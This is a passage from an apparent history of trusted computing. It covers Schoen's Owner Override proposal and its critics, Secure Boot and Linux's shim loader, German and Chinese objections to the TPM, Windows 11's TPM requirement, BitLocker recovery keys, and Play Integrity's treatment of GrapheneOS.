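Schoen accepted most of the Palladium design. He thought isolated memory, protected input and output, and sealed storage would help against real attacks. He expected that building them into hardware would save people from rewriting a great deal of software. He objected only to attestation, and only because the owner could not control its contents.

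He mainly argued that owners normally benefit when outsiders cannot tell what software they are running. For example, Microsoft's online service MSN once briefly blocked other companies' browsers. People got in anyway by disguising their browsers as bank customers had, which attestation would have prevented. MSN may have had a reason other than security, such as wanting everyone to use a program that displayed its advertisements.

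Samba, a free program, lets computers that don't run Windows act as Windows file servers. Its developers studied the messages that Windows machines exchange and wrote software that imitates them, without help from Microsoft. If Windows PCs required an attestation from each server, even a perfect imitation would fail, because Samba's hash would differ from that of Microsoft's software. Instant-messaging companies had also tried to lock out rival programs and usually disrupted them only temporarily, but attestation could have made the exclusion permanent.

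A year later, Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, added an argument that applies even when no company is hostile. Before a verifier can accept a new program, someone has to check whether it is secure, which might cost millions of dollars. Samba's developers wanted compatibility and did the work themselves. Under attestation, the verifier also has to act, and it has little reason to do so for a program that few people use. The program then loses users, which gives the next verifier even less reason to accept it.

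His example was Netrek, an open-source online game whose servers accepted only approved copies of the players' program, to deter cheating. The developers wanted outsiders to write their own versions, but someone had to examine each one. This argument is harder to answer than the one about MSN, because a competition court can order a dominant company to stop excluding its rivals, but Netrek's developers weren't trying to exclude anyone.

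### Three machines

Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed that the chip sign a report as if its registers held values the owner chose. Software could not trigger this override.

The toy register from the start-up example shows the effect. On an unaltered PC, the register ends at 6, which is the value a bank wants to see. On a PC whose operating system has been altered by a virus, it ends at 37. On a third PC, the owner has replaced the approved browser, whose measurement is 7, with one whose measurement is 8. Since 31 × 13 + 8 = 411, this PC's register ends at 7.

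| Machine | No attestation | Attestation | Attestation with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (6) | An unsigned claim to be running the approved software, which the bank cannot check | A signed 6: the PC started the approved software | A signed 6: the software is approved, or the owner has chosen to hide a change |
| Altered by a virus (37) | The same claim, since the virus can lie | A signed 37: something has changed | A signed 37: something has changed, because the virus cannot use the override |
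| Altered by its owner (7) | The same claim, if the owner sets the browser to make it | A signed 7: something has changed, and the bank can refuse the customer | A signed 6, if the owner uses the override: the bank cannot tell this PC from the unaltered one |

Ordinary attestation lets a bank detect whether the software on a customer's computer has changed. The override limits this to changes made without the owner's knowledge, which are the ones the bank needs to detect if it is trying to protect the customer.

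The table is a little too favourable to the override. An owner who always reports 6, to hide an unusual browser, will also hide any virus that arrives later. The chip could display the real value first, but few people would know how to interpret it.

Schoen (2003), in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, found a more serious problem himself, less than three months after publishing the paper. Suppose a virus has already taken over a customer's PC:

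1. The virus sends the customer's connection to the attacker's PC, which contacts the bank.
2. The bank asks for a report and supplies a nonce, which the attacker passes on to the customer's PC.
3. The customer's chip signs 37 together with the nonce. The attacker throws this report away.
4. The attacker, who owns the second PC, uses its override to sign 6 with the same nonce.
5. The bank sees a genuine chip, the right nonce and the right value, and opens a session with the attacker.

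Without an override, the attacker's chip would have had to report the software relaying the messages. Because an override lets the attacker conceal that software, the bank needs to know in advance which chip belongs to which customer. A company's IT department knows this about its own laptops, but a bank would have to register every customer's chip, and a fully anonymous signature would not help it. The override therefore preserves the warning about viruses only if the verifier can recognise the machine.

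### What the override gives up

Schoen conceded that Owner Override would end some uses of attestation. A games company could not use attestation to stop cheating, since a cheater could have his PC report an unaltered game. SETI@home, which ran its calculations on volunteers' PCs, could not be sure that a volunteer had run the real program. Nobody could enforce a rule against a computer's owner, whether to protect a film or to protect the owner from a mistake. A company could still enforce rules on its employees, because it owns the PCs they use. An export-control office checking AI chips would have the same difficulty as the games company.

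His defence was that ordinary PCs could not do any of these things in 2003, so owners would lose nothing they already had. In *Owner Override* (2003), the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold found the proposal interesting but had doubts. He pointed out that the change would ruin attestation for every service that has to guard against dishonest users, and might break copyright law in some cases. He also thought it did too little, because a company could still exclude rivals by sealing a secret to its own program and dealing only with programs that had the secret.

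An anonymous blogger's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (Unlimited Freedom, 2003) raised a similar objection, arguing that sealed storage, not attestation, was the main cause of lock-in. This is right about files that a program creates itself, since a word processor can seal them without reporting to anybody. But a company that wants to send a secret or a film to an approved program needs attestation first, because otherwise the owner could substitute another program before the data arrives. In Anderson's example, the override would let the law firm's new software pose as Microsoft Office when a client sent a document, but would not let it open files that Office had already sealed. Schoen's first version of the override, from 2002, would have let it open those files.

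Bechtold suggested regulating the verifier as an alternative, though he was not sure which approach was better. Providers would receive true reports but could refuse a program only for security reasons, so AOL could not shut out Yahoo's messaging program if it was just as secure. He admitted that companies could easily present a commercial motive as a security reason, and that the United States was unlikely to pass such a rule.

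Klaus Kursawe and Christian Stüble proposed a compromise, which Bechtold (2004) described in *Owner Override III*. The owner could send the bank a false report, but the PC would attach the true one, encrypted so that only the chip's manufacturer could open it. The bank could not turn away a customer for using an unusual browser. But if the customer later sued over a fraud, a court could have the true report opened, and a customer who had used unsupported software would bear the loss. Bechtold doubted that evidence available only afterwards would satisfy a provider that expected dishonest customers. The scheme would also leave the manufacturer with a key to everybody's true reports, much like the escrow agencies in the Clipper plan.

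### Is a report voluntary if the owner can refuse?

Trusted computing's developers had told Schoen that no one has to send an attestation. Unlimited Freedom made the fullest case for this view. It argued that customers who dislike a service's conditions can do without the service, and that critics wrongly assume the same services would exist without attestation. Because some companies will offer a service only if they can protect their data, it argued, the fair comparison is between a world with many services, some of them restricted, and a world with fewer.

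This works for a service that attestation makes possible. If a studio would never otherwise rent films to PC owners, someone who refuses its terms is no worse off. It does not work for a bank's existing website, where a customer with an unusual browser may lose access without having changed anything. Schoen (2003) wrote in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* that such people lose out because others decide to opt in.

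Refusing also reveals information, because once most customers send a signed 6, the bank can guess that a customer who sends nothing has something other than 6. In his comments to Intel, Schoen compared this with the secret ballot, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that it is useless to threaten or bribe voters who cannot prove how they voted. An optional receipt would remove this protection, because an employer could ask for it and draw conclusions from a refusal. Owner Override resembles a polling station that will print a receipt for any candidate the voter names.

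The comparison is limited because a bank has a proper interest in preventing fraud, while an employer has none in an employee's vote. Finney (2007), in *remote-attestation is not required*, argued that people sometimes benefit from being able to prove the truth. Some customers make a payment and then falsely claim that a criminal tricked them. If a bank could rule out such claims, its fraud losses might fall, and honest customers would benefit indirectly. But this gives customers a reason to accept attestation in return for something, such as lower fees, and they can bargain for that only if they can realistically refuse. As with Anderson's off switch, the option to refuse is much less useful once nearly everyone else has complied.

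### The consortium's principles

The Trusted Computing Group responded to such criticism with rules for using the chip, which it drafted in late 2003 and published in mid-2005. Schneier's *Trusted Computing Best Practices* lists the six headings: security, privacy, interoperability, portability of data, controllability and ease of use. Under these rules, owners had to opt in, and coercing people into using the chip was "not an appropriate use of the TCG technology".

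The draft that Schoen reviewed in October 2004 was less firm. It allowed coercion when "completely appropriate", and suggested that a bank that did not insist on attestation might soon become insolvent. Schoen replied that no bank insisted on it at the time, and that even the recent rise in phishing had caused no well-known bank failures. He also thought an exception for business necessity would spread, because if one company gained customers or money by demanding attestations, its competitors could say that they had to do the same.

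The draft allowed a program to refuse to work with another only for "clearly-articulated security goals". Schoen asked who a company had to articulate these goals to, and what would not count as one. A developer might say that even blocking unauthorised software for disabled people was a security goal. The published version required the goals to be "clearly-disclosed and publicly-available", which dealt with his first question but not his second. Schneier, who otherwise liked the document, also complained that the consortium had not defined security.

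The word "control" was just as ambiguous. Intel and the consortium used it to mean that owners could switch attestation on or off. Schoen replied that by this standard, people control a computer if they can turn the power on and off. Bechtold, commenting on the published version for Stanford CIS (2005), pointed out that a network operator might claim to be the owner of a customer's phone and treat the customer as a mere user, with far fewer rights over the chip. The operator would then hold the Owner Override.

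The consortium admitted that it could do little about a manufacturer determined to ignore the principles. It owned none of the patents needed to make the chips, so it could not write conditions into a licence. In January 2005 Anderson told a conference in Berlin that it should have organised itself to have that power. Bechtold doubted that the members would ever have agreed to pool their patents. But Intel, a member, was already using licences to enforce rules elsewhere. Schoen pointed out that Intel and four partners licensed a DRM technology, DTCP, under a binding 49-page contract, while Intel's policy on protecting owners was voluntary and less than a twelfth as long. Schneier thought governments could enforce the principles by buying only computers that complied.

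### Why the companies did not adopt it

By the end of 2003, no company had shown Schoen much interest in the override. He thought some of their objections were correct. A company cannot give customers complete control and also protect them from their own mistakes. For example, a criminal might persuade an owner to use the override, and nobody had designed a screen that would make the consequences clear.

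In 2004, Schoen reported that members of the consortium also had a commercial objection. A company that shared trade secrets under a contract might want the recipient's PCs to enforce the contract. An override would let the recipient break its promise, so the promise would be worth less. Schoen called the market for such enforcement "mostly speculative", but offered four alternatives, two of which would have kept some attestation between companies.

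The simplest option was to remove attestation and keep sealed storage. An administrator would start a clean PC and seal a secret on it. The PC could later prove it was in the same state by showing that it could unseal the secret. Only people who trusted the administrator could interpret this proof.

Another option, suggested by Nikita Borisov, was to give owners the private key that signs the reports. Biddle (2002) had written in *Cryptogram* that Palladium made no assumptions about who installed its keys. But a bank could still have refused any key that a manufacturer had not certified.

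A third idea was to let only named organisations verify each other's chips, after making arrangements offline, though Schoen had not worked out how. His last suggestion was to make reports slow to check by having the chip include a secret random number in what it signs, which the verifier would have to guess. If the number has 30 bits, for example, a verifier making a million guesses a second needs about nine minutes on average to find it. A company could check 20 laptops in three hours on one processor, but a bank with a million log-ins a day would need more than 6,000 processors running constantly. To stop a rich verifier from splitting up each search, Schoen proposed a puzzle whose steps must be done one after another, so that every customer would have to wait.

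Nothing suggests that the consortium took up any of these. In *TPM & disk crypto* (2006), the pseudonymous cyphrpunk, who was not an insider, had heard of no serious work on an override and thought the companies were waiting for the controversy to die down. Commercial incentives probably explain most of this. A company checking its own PCs gains little from an override, and a company relying on another's promises would be worse off with one. Home users had the most to gain, but hardly any services demanded attestations from them. Schoen (2005) reported from Microsoft's hardware conference that the company had left remote attestation out of the next version of Windows.

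Some people on both sides thought it more sensible to drop attestation altogether. Unlimited Freedom compared the override to fixing digital certificates by letting anyone forge them. In *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, Stallman later made rejecting remote attestation part of his definition of a loyal computer.

### Checking the chip itself

Schoen's paper also raised a worry, which he credited to the German cryptographer Rüdiger Weis, that owners cannot tell whether a manufacturer has built a chip to the published specification. No override could remove this worry. Any hardware might contain hidden functions, but they are more worrying in a TPM because it holds secret keys and produces data that leaves the PC.

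A chip could be designed to leak a key without behaving oddly. Some signature methods include a random number in each signature. The chip could replace that number with part of the owner's key, encrypted so that only the manufacturer can read it. To everyone else, well-encrypted data looks like a random number. If each signature had room for 16 bytes, the manufacturer could recover a 128-byte secret from eight signatures. Weis and Bogk (2004) said that such hidden channels were easy to build. They also quoted a warning that combining the TPM with the main processor or chipset would make the TPM harder to examine.

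Outsiders can at least test whether a chip responds correctly. Winandy (2006) and four colleagues built a prototype test suite and found that many TPMs did not meet the specification and had bugs. Some returned the wrong error codes, which could help an attacker identify the model. These look like ordinary mistakes, but they had reached the market in chips whose purpose was to be reliable. Such tests would not find Weis's hidden channel, because a chip could leak its key that way and still pass them all.

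## Secure Boot, Windows 11 and the objections of Germany and China

Stallman warned in 2002 that under some trusted computing designs nobody could install a free operating system. A TPM cannot block an operating system, because it only records what a PC starts. But in 2011 Microsoft announced that PCs certified for Windows 8 would have to ship with Secure Boot switched on. This feature checks each program involved in starting the PC and refuses to run any without an approved signature. It does not need a TPM, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot Overview*.

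### Refusing instead of recording

Secure Boot belongs to UEFI, the standard for the built-in start-up software, or firmware, that replaced the PC's old BIOS. Mangefeste, in *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*, a reply to Microsoft's critics, described the keys and lists that the firmware uses:

- The PC's manufacturer installs a platform key, which protects the rest of the arrangement.
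- Companies that hold a key exchange key, such as Microsoft, can update the two lists below.
- The allowed list contains the keys of approved software makers.
- The disallowed list contains the hashes of programs that must not run, even if they have a valid signature.

In the toy example, a PC with a TPM started the altered operating system, whose measurement was 46, and the register ended at 37. With Secure Boot, the firmware checks the loader's signature and the loader checks the operating system's. If somebody has altered the operating system, its signature is no longer valid and the PC stops booting. An official security update passes because its maker has signed it too. But an old version with a known flaw also passes until someone adds it to the disallowed list.

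Secure Boot by itself leaves no evidence that the PC ran only approved software. On PCs with a TPM, Windows 8 therefore also stored measurements of the startup software in the chip, and security software could send them to a remote verifier.

The disallowed list is the kind of revocation list that Safford could not find in the 2002 TCPA specifications. A different consortium wrote it, and it has a good security purpose, but it confirms Back's warning that such a function could come later.

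### How Linux kept running

Matthew Garrett, then a Linux developer at Red Hat, started the dispute over Secure Boot with a post on his blog, mjg59, on 20 September 2011. With Secure Boot on, a PC with only Microsoft's and the manufacturer's keys would not start an ordinary copy of Linux. Garrett saw no sign that Microsoft would forbid manufacturers from letting users turn Secure Boot off, but he expected some to leave out the option because they did as little firmware work as possible.

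Anderson was less restrained, writing in *Trusted Computing 2.0* (2011), on the Cambridge security group's blog Light Blue Touchpaper, that this could be worse than the earlier plans. Under those plans, Linux would at least have run, though without the keys to protected Windows media. Two days later Microsoft's Tony Mangefeste replied that "the customer is in control of their PC" and showed a Samsung tablet with a setting to turn Secure Boot off. But he also wrote that manufacturers were free to choose how to support this, which had been Garrett's worry.

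By January 2012 Microsoft's new certification rules, quoted in *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices* (Williamson, 2012), required ordinary PCs to let anyone physically present turn Secure Boot off or add keys for other operating systems. Microsoft prohibited both on devices with ARM processors, which were mostly phones and tablets at the time.

Williamson, writing for the Software Freedom Law Center, argued that security could not explain the difference, since Microsoft required on one kind of machine what it banned on the other. He suggested commercial reasons. Microsoft had about 90 percent of the market for PC operating systems, so locking out rivals there might attract competition regulators, but it had only a tiny share of the mobile market. Many of its customers also wanted to install Windows 7 on new PCs, whereas no older version of Windows ran on ARM.

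These motives are guesses, but the one about Windows 7 is persuasive, because without a switch to turn Secure Boot off, Microsoft would have locked out its own customers who wanted Windows 7. Linux users probably got that switch partly because other people disliked Windows 8. Williamson feared that the ARM rule would spread to laptops, but the first Windows tablets with ARM chips sold badly, and many later ARM laptops let their owners turn Secure Boot off.

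Schoen had proposed the same test of physical presence for Owner Override, which would have let owners hide software changes from a verifier. Switching off Secure Boot lets the owner run any software, but a PC with a TPM records whether Secure Boot is on, so the owner cannot hide the change.

Garrett didn't think that letting owners add keys was enough. He explained in a second post on mjg59 in January 2012 that the rules did not specify the menu's layout or the keys' format, so nobody could write instructions that worked for every PC. Someone also had to add the keys at each machine in person, which was impractical for a company installing Linux on thousands of PCs. Linux distributions, the organisations that package and publish versions of Linux, could sign their software with their own keys, but they could not make every manufacturer include those keys.

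An attacker could use even a signed Linux to compromise Windows, by loading a malicious driver that imitated the firmware and then starting Windows inside the imitation. Windows would appear to have started securely while the attacker recorded the owner's password. To prevent this, a signed Linux has to reject unsigned drivers, including those that owners write themselves.

The practical solution was a small loader called the shim. Microsoft had arranged with VeriSign to sign other companies' start-up programs for a $99 fee, as TechCentral.ie's *Potential Windows 10 lock-out worries Linux users* reported. The arrangement works like this:

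1. A PC's firmware finds Microsoft's signature on the shim and runs it.
2. The shim checks the next loader against the Linux distribution's own key, which the shim contains.
3. An owner who wants to run something else can add another key to the shim's list, and confirms this at the keyboard during start-up.

Matthew Garrett told the 2012 Linux Security Summit that Linux would run on PCs certified for Windows 8 after all, according to Edge (2012) in *LSS*. He then released a signed shim that small distributions could use without getting a key from Microsoft, TrueSatan reported on Slashdot in *Matthew Garrett Makes Available Secure Bootloader For Linux Distros*.

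Garrett had warned that Linux would be in an awkward position if Microsoft later changed its rules, and Microsoft changed them in 2015. TechRadar's *Microsoft's Windows 10 secure boot ruling spells trouble for Linux lovers, dual-booters* reported that manufacturers of Windows 10 computers could decide whether to let users turn Secure Boot off. Most manufacturers kept the option. In 2022 some new laptops shipped with Microsoft's key for third-party software disabled, so owners had to change a firmware setting before they could start Linux.

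In August 2024, a Windows security update stopped older Linux boot loaders from starting on many PCs that had both Windows and Linux installed. Microsoft had meant to exclude those PCs from the change, but its check failed to detect some of them. Owners could start Linux again by turning off Secure Boot, an option they still had because of the 2012 concession.

### Germany asks for an off switch

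The German government had been following trusted computing since 2002. It told the Bundestag that its information security agency, the BSI, had set up a group of 17 people in August of that year to examine the TPM and Palladium. In November 2012 the interior ministry published a position paper on trusted computing and Secure Boot. The Free Software Foundation Europe welcomed the paper, which included many demands the foundation had campaigned for.

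The ministry wanted device owners to have complete control over these security systems, and to give that control to others only by informed consent. FSFE (2012) reported that the ministry asked for the systems to be off when a device was delivered. It also wanted owners to be able to switch them off again later without harming any hardware or software "that does not use trusted computing".

That last phrase limits the demand considerably, because a bank whose program uses trusted computing may still turn away an owner who has switched it off. The ministry protected the owner's control of the machine but left out the objection that Schoen and Anderson thought most important.

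The government also could not enforce the paper. The FSFE wanted the government to apply it when buying computers, much as Schneier had suggested for the Trusted Computing Group's principles. The following July, Kirschner (2013), the FSFE's German co-ordinator, wrote to the consumer protection minister that manufacturers had not yet reacted.

In August 2013, amid Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, Zeit Online published a report based on internal German government documents. In one of them, from early 2012, the economics ministry called this form of trusted computing unacceptable for federal offices and critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Warns on the Security Dangers of Windows 8* summarised the objections to the new TPM 2.0: it would be on by default, users could not opt out, and the operating system would control it. The fear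 was that American law could force Microsoft to give the chip's keys to the National Security Agency (NSA). Zeit also reported that German officials had tried to influence the TPM 2.0 standard and had been rebuffed.

Infosecurity Magazine repeated a mistake from 2002 by describing the TPM as controlling which software could run. Some coverage also exaggerated what the government had done. Wolf Street's *German Gov. CONFIRMS* said the BSI had told federal offices not to use Windows 8 with TPM 2.0. In its own statement, which FSFE members quoted on a mailing list (FSFE, 2013), the BSI said it was not warning the public, companies or the federal administration against Windows 8.

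The statement was still critical. The BSI thought that Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0 could make some people safer, particularly those who could not look after their own security and trusted the manufacturer to do it. But it saw a "loss of control" over the operating system and the hardware. As translated in emptywheel's *Not-So-Trusted Computing*, the BSI warned that an error in the hardware or operating system, or by the owner, could make a PC permanently unusable, and that outsiders could use the same mechanisms for sabotage. It considered use responsible only if people opted in deliberately and could opt out later.

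The BSI did not allege a back door or explain exactly how control would be lost, as NDTV's *Windows 8 PCs vulnerable to cyber threats warns German agency* noted. Microsoft denied giving anyone such access and obtained a temporary injunction against the Zeit article, Kirschner (2013) told the FSFE's list. It also defended turning the TPM on by default. A spokesperson argued in Silicon UK's *Microsoft Seeks Calm On German Security Panic Over Windows 8* that most people never change the defaults, so an opt-in would leave them less secure. Governments that disagreed could buy PCs without a TPM.

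Anderson had used the same fact for the opposite purpose in 2011, when he wrote that most users wouldn't opt out even if they could. He and Microsoft were both right that most users keep the default, so whoever chooses it decides for most people. Microsoft's argument is strong for a family that would never find the setting, but weaker for a federal ministry, whose own technicians set up its PCs and could easily switch the chip on.

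Germany's objections changed little in Windows. The BSI's *SiSyPHuS Win10* later examined how Windows 10 uses the TPM. If an owner had first taken control of the chip in Linux, Windows 10 did not consider it trustworthy, and its settings gave the user no way to enter the owner's password. The owner therefore could not easily keep control of the chip and still use all of its functions in Windows.

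### China asks for its own algorithms

China objected more to who designed the TPM than to what it did. Chinese rules from 1999 required a permit to import or sell foreign encryption products such as TPMs, so manufacturers often sold PCs there without a TPM or with the chip disabled.

In 2007 China's cryptography authority published a specification for a domestic equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module. Like a TPM, it stores measurements, seals data and signs reports, but it uses the Chinese algorithms SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. A Chinese office could use the module to check its own PCs without relying on an American standard or a foreign chip maker, but the change of algorithms did not address objections to attestation itself.

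The older TPM could not support these algorithms. The TPM 1.2 specification fixed the hash function as SHA-1, which produces a 20-byte hash. The registers were exactly that size, so they could not hold a 32-byte SM3 hash.

TPM 2.0 solved this by giving each algorithm an identification number and letting manufacturers choose which ones to build in. A chip can also have several banks of registers, one for each hash function. Suppose one bank in the toy example uses the old rule and the other uses (17x + m) mod 101. The unaltered start-up, with measurements 12, 45 and 7, then leaves 6 in the first bank and 99 in the second. (With real hash functions, each program's measurement would also differ between banks.) An American verifier can ask for the first value and a Chinese verifier for the second.

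Allowing Chinese algorithms was an easy concession for the consortium, because it did not alter the balance between owner and verifier. Germany's demand that the chip be opt-in would have reduced the number of PCs with a working chip, whereas Chinese algorithms could only increase it. China was also a very large market. A Chinese company, Nationz, now makes TPM 2.0 chips. Since 2020, Chinese law has exempted encryption in mass-market consumer products from import licences.

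The Chinese government also used its purchasing power over Windows. In May 2014 it excluded Windows 8 from government computer purchases, though there is no good evidence that the TPM was the reason. Three years later Microsoft presented an edition of Windows 10 for Chinese officials, developed with a state-owned company, that could use China's own encryption. Microsoft thus gave China a separate product, whereas it told Germany that its preferred policy was "ill-advised".

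### The red button

At a conference in Berlin, Anderson joked about an American president having a button to turn off China's PCs, and a heckler asked about the button for Europe's PCs. Germany and China both had reason to take the possibility seriously, since most of their PCs ran an American operating system.

Secure Boot gives Microsoft something a little like a button for disabling PCs remotely. Microsoft could sign an update that put its own Windows loader on the disallowed list, and any PC that installed the update would then fail to start. But an owner could get round this by switching Secure Boot off, so Anderson's 2002 claim that an off switch would not help was wrong for this mechanism. A government office could also test updates on a few machines before installing them on the rest, and a PC without an internet connection would never receive the update.

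An American company can disable foreign PCs more simply with an ordinary software update. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines worldwide with a faulty update. The failure involved neither Secure Boot nor the TPM, although encrypted disks slowed repairs because technicians needed a recovery key for each one. Neither China's algorithms nor Germany's opt-in would have protected a PC from that update.

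Anderson later worried, in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trusted Computing 2.1* (2011), that a government might force Microsoft to approve the government's spyware. He had removed a Turkish agency's certificate from his browser, but he did not know how to find and block every foreign government's Secure Boot key. This worry is harder to dismiss than the red button, because a government that wants to spy on a few people has no reason to let anyone notice. But Microsoft is not known to have signed such software on a government's orders.

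### Why the Windows 11 requirement succeeded

According to 3DCenter's *Trusted Computing ist ab 2015 Pflicht für neue PCs mit Windows 8.1* (2013), Microsoft planned to require TPM 2.0 in certified PCs from the beginning of 2015. The requirement eventually took effect for new models in July 2016. Windows 11, released in October 2021, requires a TPM 2.0 and a PC capable of Secure Boot, though the owner may leave Secure Boot off. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025 but offered another year of security updates to home users who signed up.

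Microsoft required manufacturers to include a TPM five years before it required users to have one, so by 2021 most recent PCs already had one, often as a function of the main processor instead of a separate chip. Manufacturers that wanted to sell certified Windows PCs could not drop the TPM, even if buyers did not ask for it. Zaba had expected them to drop it if buyers saw no use for it.

People complained about Windows 11 mostly because they had to replace PCs that still worked. Microsoft's list of supported processors excluded many machines that had a TPM 2.0. The chip's uses had also become more ordinary. *Trusted Platform Module*, a 2026 bachelor's thesis from Hamburg, covers disk encryption and signing in with Windows Hello as well as attestation. The first two protect a PC's owner from thieves and don't require the PC to report to anyone.

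By then, some Linux developers had come to accept trusted computing. In December 2021, Neal Gompa wrote on a Fedora mailing list that it had been a success in many ways. Zaitsev (2021) replied that all hardware TPMs were proprietary and "We can't trust them." Weis had made much the same objection in 2004, and neither the off switch nor the shim had addressed it. But those two concessions let Linux users keep using Linux, which removed the most immediate grievance. If Microsoft had applied its ARM rule to every PC in 2012, the opposition would probably have been much stronger, and regulators might have joined it.

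### Certificates that expire

The signatures on Windows and the Linux shim depended on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, which expired between June and October 2026. A PC with only the old certificates still starts, because the firmware does not check their expiry dates. But it can no longer receive security updates for the Windows loader or Secure Boot, as Lenovo Press' *Updating Windows Boot Manager and WinPE Windows UEFI CA 2023 Certificate* warned in March.

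Replacing the certificates also helps against an attack called bitpixie, which defeats BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, on a stolen laptop:

1. The thief starts the laptop with an old Windows loader that has a known flaw.
2. The firmware accepts the loader, because Microsoft signed it with the 2011 certificate.
3. The TPM releases the disk key, because in the usual configuration BitLocker relies on a measurement of who signed the loader, not of the exact version.
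4. The old loader leaves the key in memory, where the thief's own software can read it.

A start-up PIN stops a thief who does not know it. Otherwise, the thorough remedy is for the PC to reject everything Microsoft signed with the 2011 certificate. The PC first needs the 2023 certificate and a new boot loader, or it will reject its own copy of Windows.

Windows installs the new certificates through a scheduled task, and Microsoft says a PC cannot get them this way if that task is disabled. Linux-only users instead need an update from the PC's manufacturer or their Linux distribution. Without that update, the firmware will refuse a future shim that carries only the new signature. Fifteen years after Garrett's first post, Linux users who keep Secure Boot on with its standard keys still depend on Microsoft to sign their loader.

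### The spare key

A repair or a firmware update can lock owners out of a sealed disk, so BitLocker also has a recovery key, a 48-digit number they can type in to unlock it. On many home PCs, Windows turns encryption on automatically when the owner signs in with a Microsoft account, and stores the key in that account.

In January 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it gives recovery keys to the authorities when it receives a valid legal order. It had given the FBI the keys to three laptops in a fraud investigation on Guam. Microsoft said it received about 20 such requests a year and often could not help because the owner had not stored the key with the company.

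*Proprietary Insecurity*, a list kept by Stallman's GNU Project, says that Windows reports all its encryption keys to Microsoft and prevents users from choosing their own. This overstates the problem, because an owner can keep the recovery key on paper or on a USB stick, and a company can keep its employees' keys on its own servers. But the list is right that Microsoft cannot refuse a lawful demand for a key it holds.

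Microsoft's storage of recovery keys resembles Clipper, with a private company in place of the escrow agencies. The government did not have to require it, because customers who might lose their keys had a good reason to want a backup. In 2013 the Germans had feared that the NSA would obtain keys from the TPM. In the Guam case, the FBI did not need anything from the TPM because Microsoft had a copy of the recovery key. Owners can delete that copy from their accounts, but many do not know that Windows put it there.

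## Remote attestation on phones, in browsers and in games

BitLocker and Windows Hello use a PC's TPM without any outside party requiring a report from it. In a 2015 postscript to his essay, Stallman concluded that these chips were "not dangerous". He wrote that they had been a "total failure" as a way for film companies to check a viewer's software, and that only innocent uses had survived, such as detecting secret changes to a system. He warned that a later attempt might succeed. By 2022 he thought one had succeeded, and he called the threat he had described twenty years earlier "terrifyingly real".

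One of his reasons was that TPM 2.0 "really does support remote attestation". This is a weak reason, because TPM 1.2 had supported it too, and there is still no sign that film companies use either. His better evidence was that verifiers had begun to require attestation on phones, years after the technology became available. Some bank apps were already using Google's SafetyNet service, which told an app whether a phone was running an official version of Android, to keep out people with a modified version.

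### From the app's request to the bank's decision

The response SafetyNet sent to an app contained a nonce, the app's name and two yes-or-no results. The stricter result showed whether the phone matched a model that had passed Google's compatibility tests. Google announced a successor, Play Integrity, in 2022 and switched SafetyNet off in January 2025, according to its *About the SafetyNet Attestation API deprecation*.

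Suppose a customer uses a bank's app to send someone €500. With Play Integrity, the check works roughly like this:

1. The app computes a hash of the payment details and asks Google Play for a verdict, supplying the hash.
2. Google examines evidence from the phone. On Android 13 and later, this includes a record signed by the phone's secure hardware, which shows whether the start-up loader is locked and whose operating system it started.
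3. Google returns a verdict that contains the hash, and the app passes it to the bank's server.
4. The server checks that the hash matches this payment, so that nobody can attach the verdict to a different one.
5. The bank decides whether to make the payment, limit it, ask for further proof or refuse.

A TPM sends measurements for the verifier to interpret. Here Google interprets the evidence and tells the bank whether the app is an unaltered copy, whether the customer got it from Google's app store, and how far Google trusts the phone. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels of trust, which the company tightened in May 2025.

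| Level | What the phone needs on Android 13 or later |
|---|---|
| Basic | Real Android hardware that can sign a record of its state. The loader may be unlocked and the system altered |
| Device | A locked loader and a manufacturer's system that Google has certified |
| Strong | The same, plus security updates from the past year |

Google estimated that the update rule would reduce "strong" verdicts by about 14.5 percent. A certified phone that fails the rule still receives a "device" verdict, however old its software is.

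Google says that Play Integrity does not block anyone, because each app's developer decides what to do with the verdict. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* advises developers to challenge suspicious phones before a sensitive action instead of turning them away. Safford similarly defended the TPM as a chip that provides information on request and controls nothing. The defence is weaker here, because Google also decides what counts as a good verdict. If a bank wants to accept phones running a well-made independent operating system and relies on these levels alone, it must accept the "basic" level, which a phone with an altered system can also get.

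### GrapheneOS

GrapheneOS is a security-hardened version of Android for Google's Pixel phones. The owner can relock the bootloader after installing it, and the phone then checks at every start that the system carries GrapheneOS's signature. But GrapheneOS fails the "device" level because Google has not certified it. Apps that require this level therefore reject it for lacking Google's approval, however secure it is.

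Apps can identify a phone's operating system from the signed hardware record, which includes a fingerprint of the key that the phone used to check that system. GrapheneOS publishes its fingerprints for 21 Pixel models, and a bank could add them to its list of acceptable systems without asking Google for a verdict. Daniel Micay, a GrapheneOS developer, called this "a much stronger interface" than Play Integrity in heise online's *Too much Google*. Several European banks already accept GrapheneOS this way, according to its developers.

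The developers say that other apps refuse their system only because it does not license Google's apps, and that this protects Google's business, not customers. They are right about what the "device" level measures. In August 2026 they pointed out that Revolut, a financial app that some GrapheneOS users could not log in to, still supported Android 9, which came out in 2018. Horne (2026) reported in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* that Revolut gave security as its reason, but it is hard to see how a system that old could be safer than a current one.

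But a bank can reject GrapheneOS even if it doesn't care about Google's business. To accept it, the bank would have to examine a system that few of its customers use and add a new fingerprint for each new phone, whereas Google supplies a ready-made verdict. Schoen described the same burden in 2004 using the online game Netrek, and a bank gains even less from the work than Netrek's developers did.

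Unlike Stallman, GrapheneOS accepts some uses of remote attestation. It offers an app that uses remote attestation to check phones, and mainly wants services to accept its keys. Replacing Google with another organization would not satisfy it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in March 2026 GrapheneOS called on developers to boycott Unified Attestation, a European alternative to Play Integrity that it considered no better.

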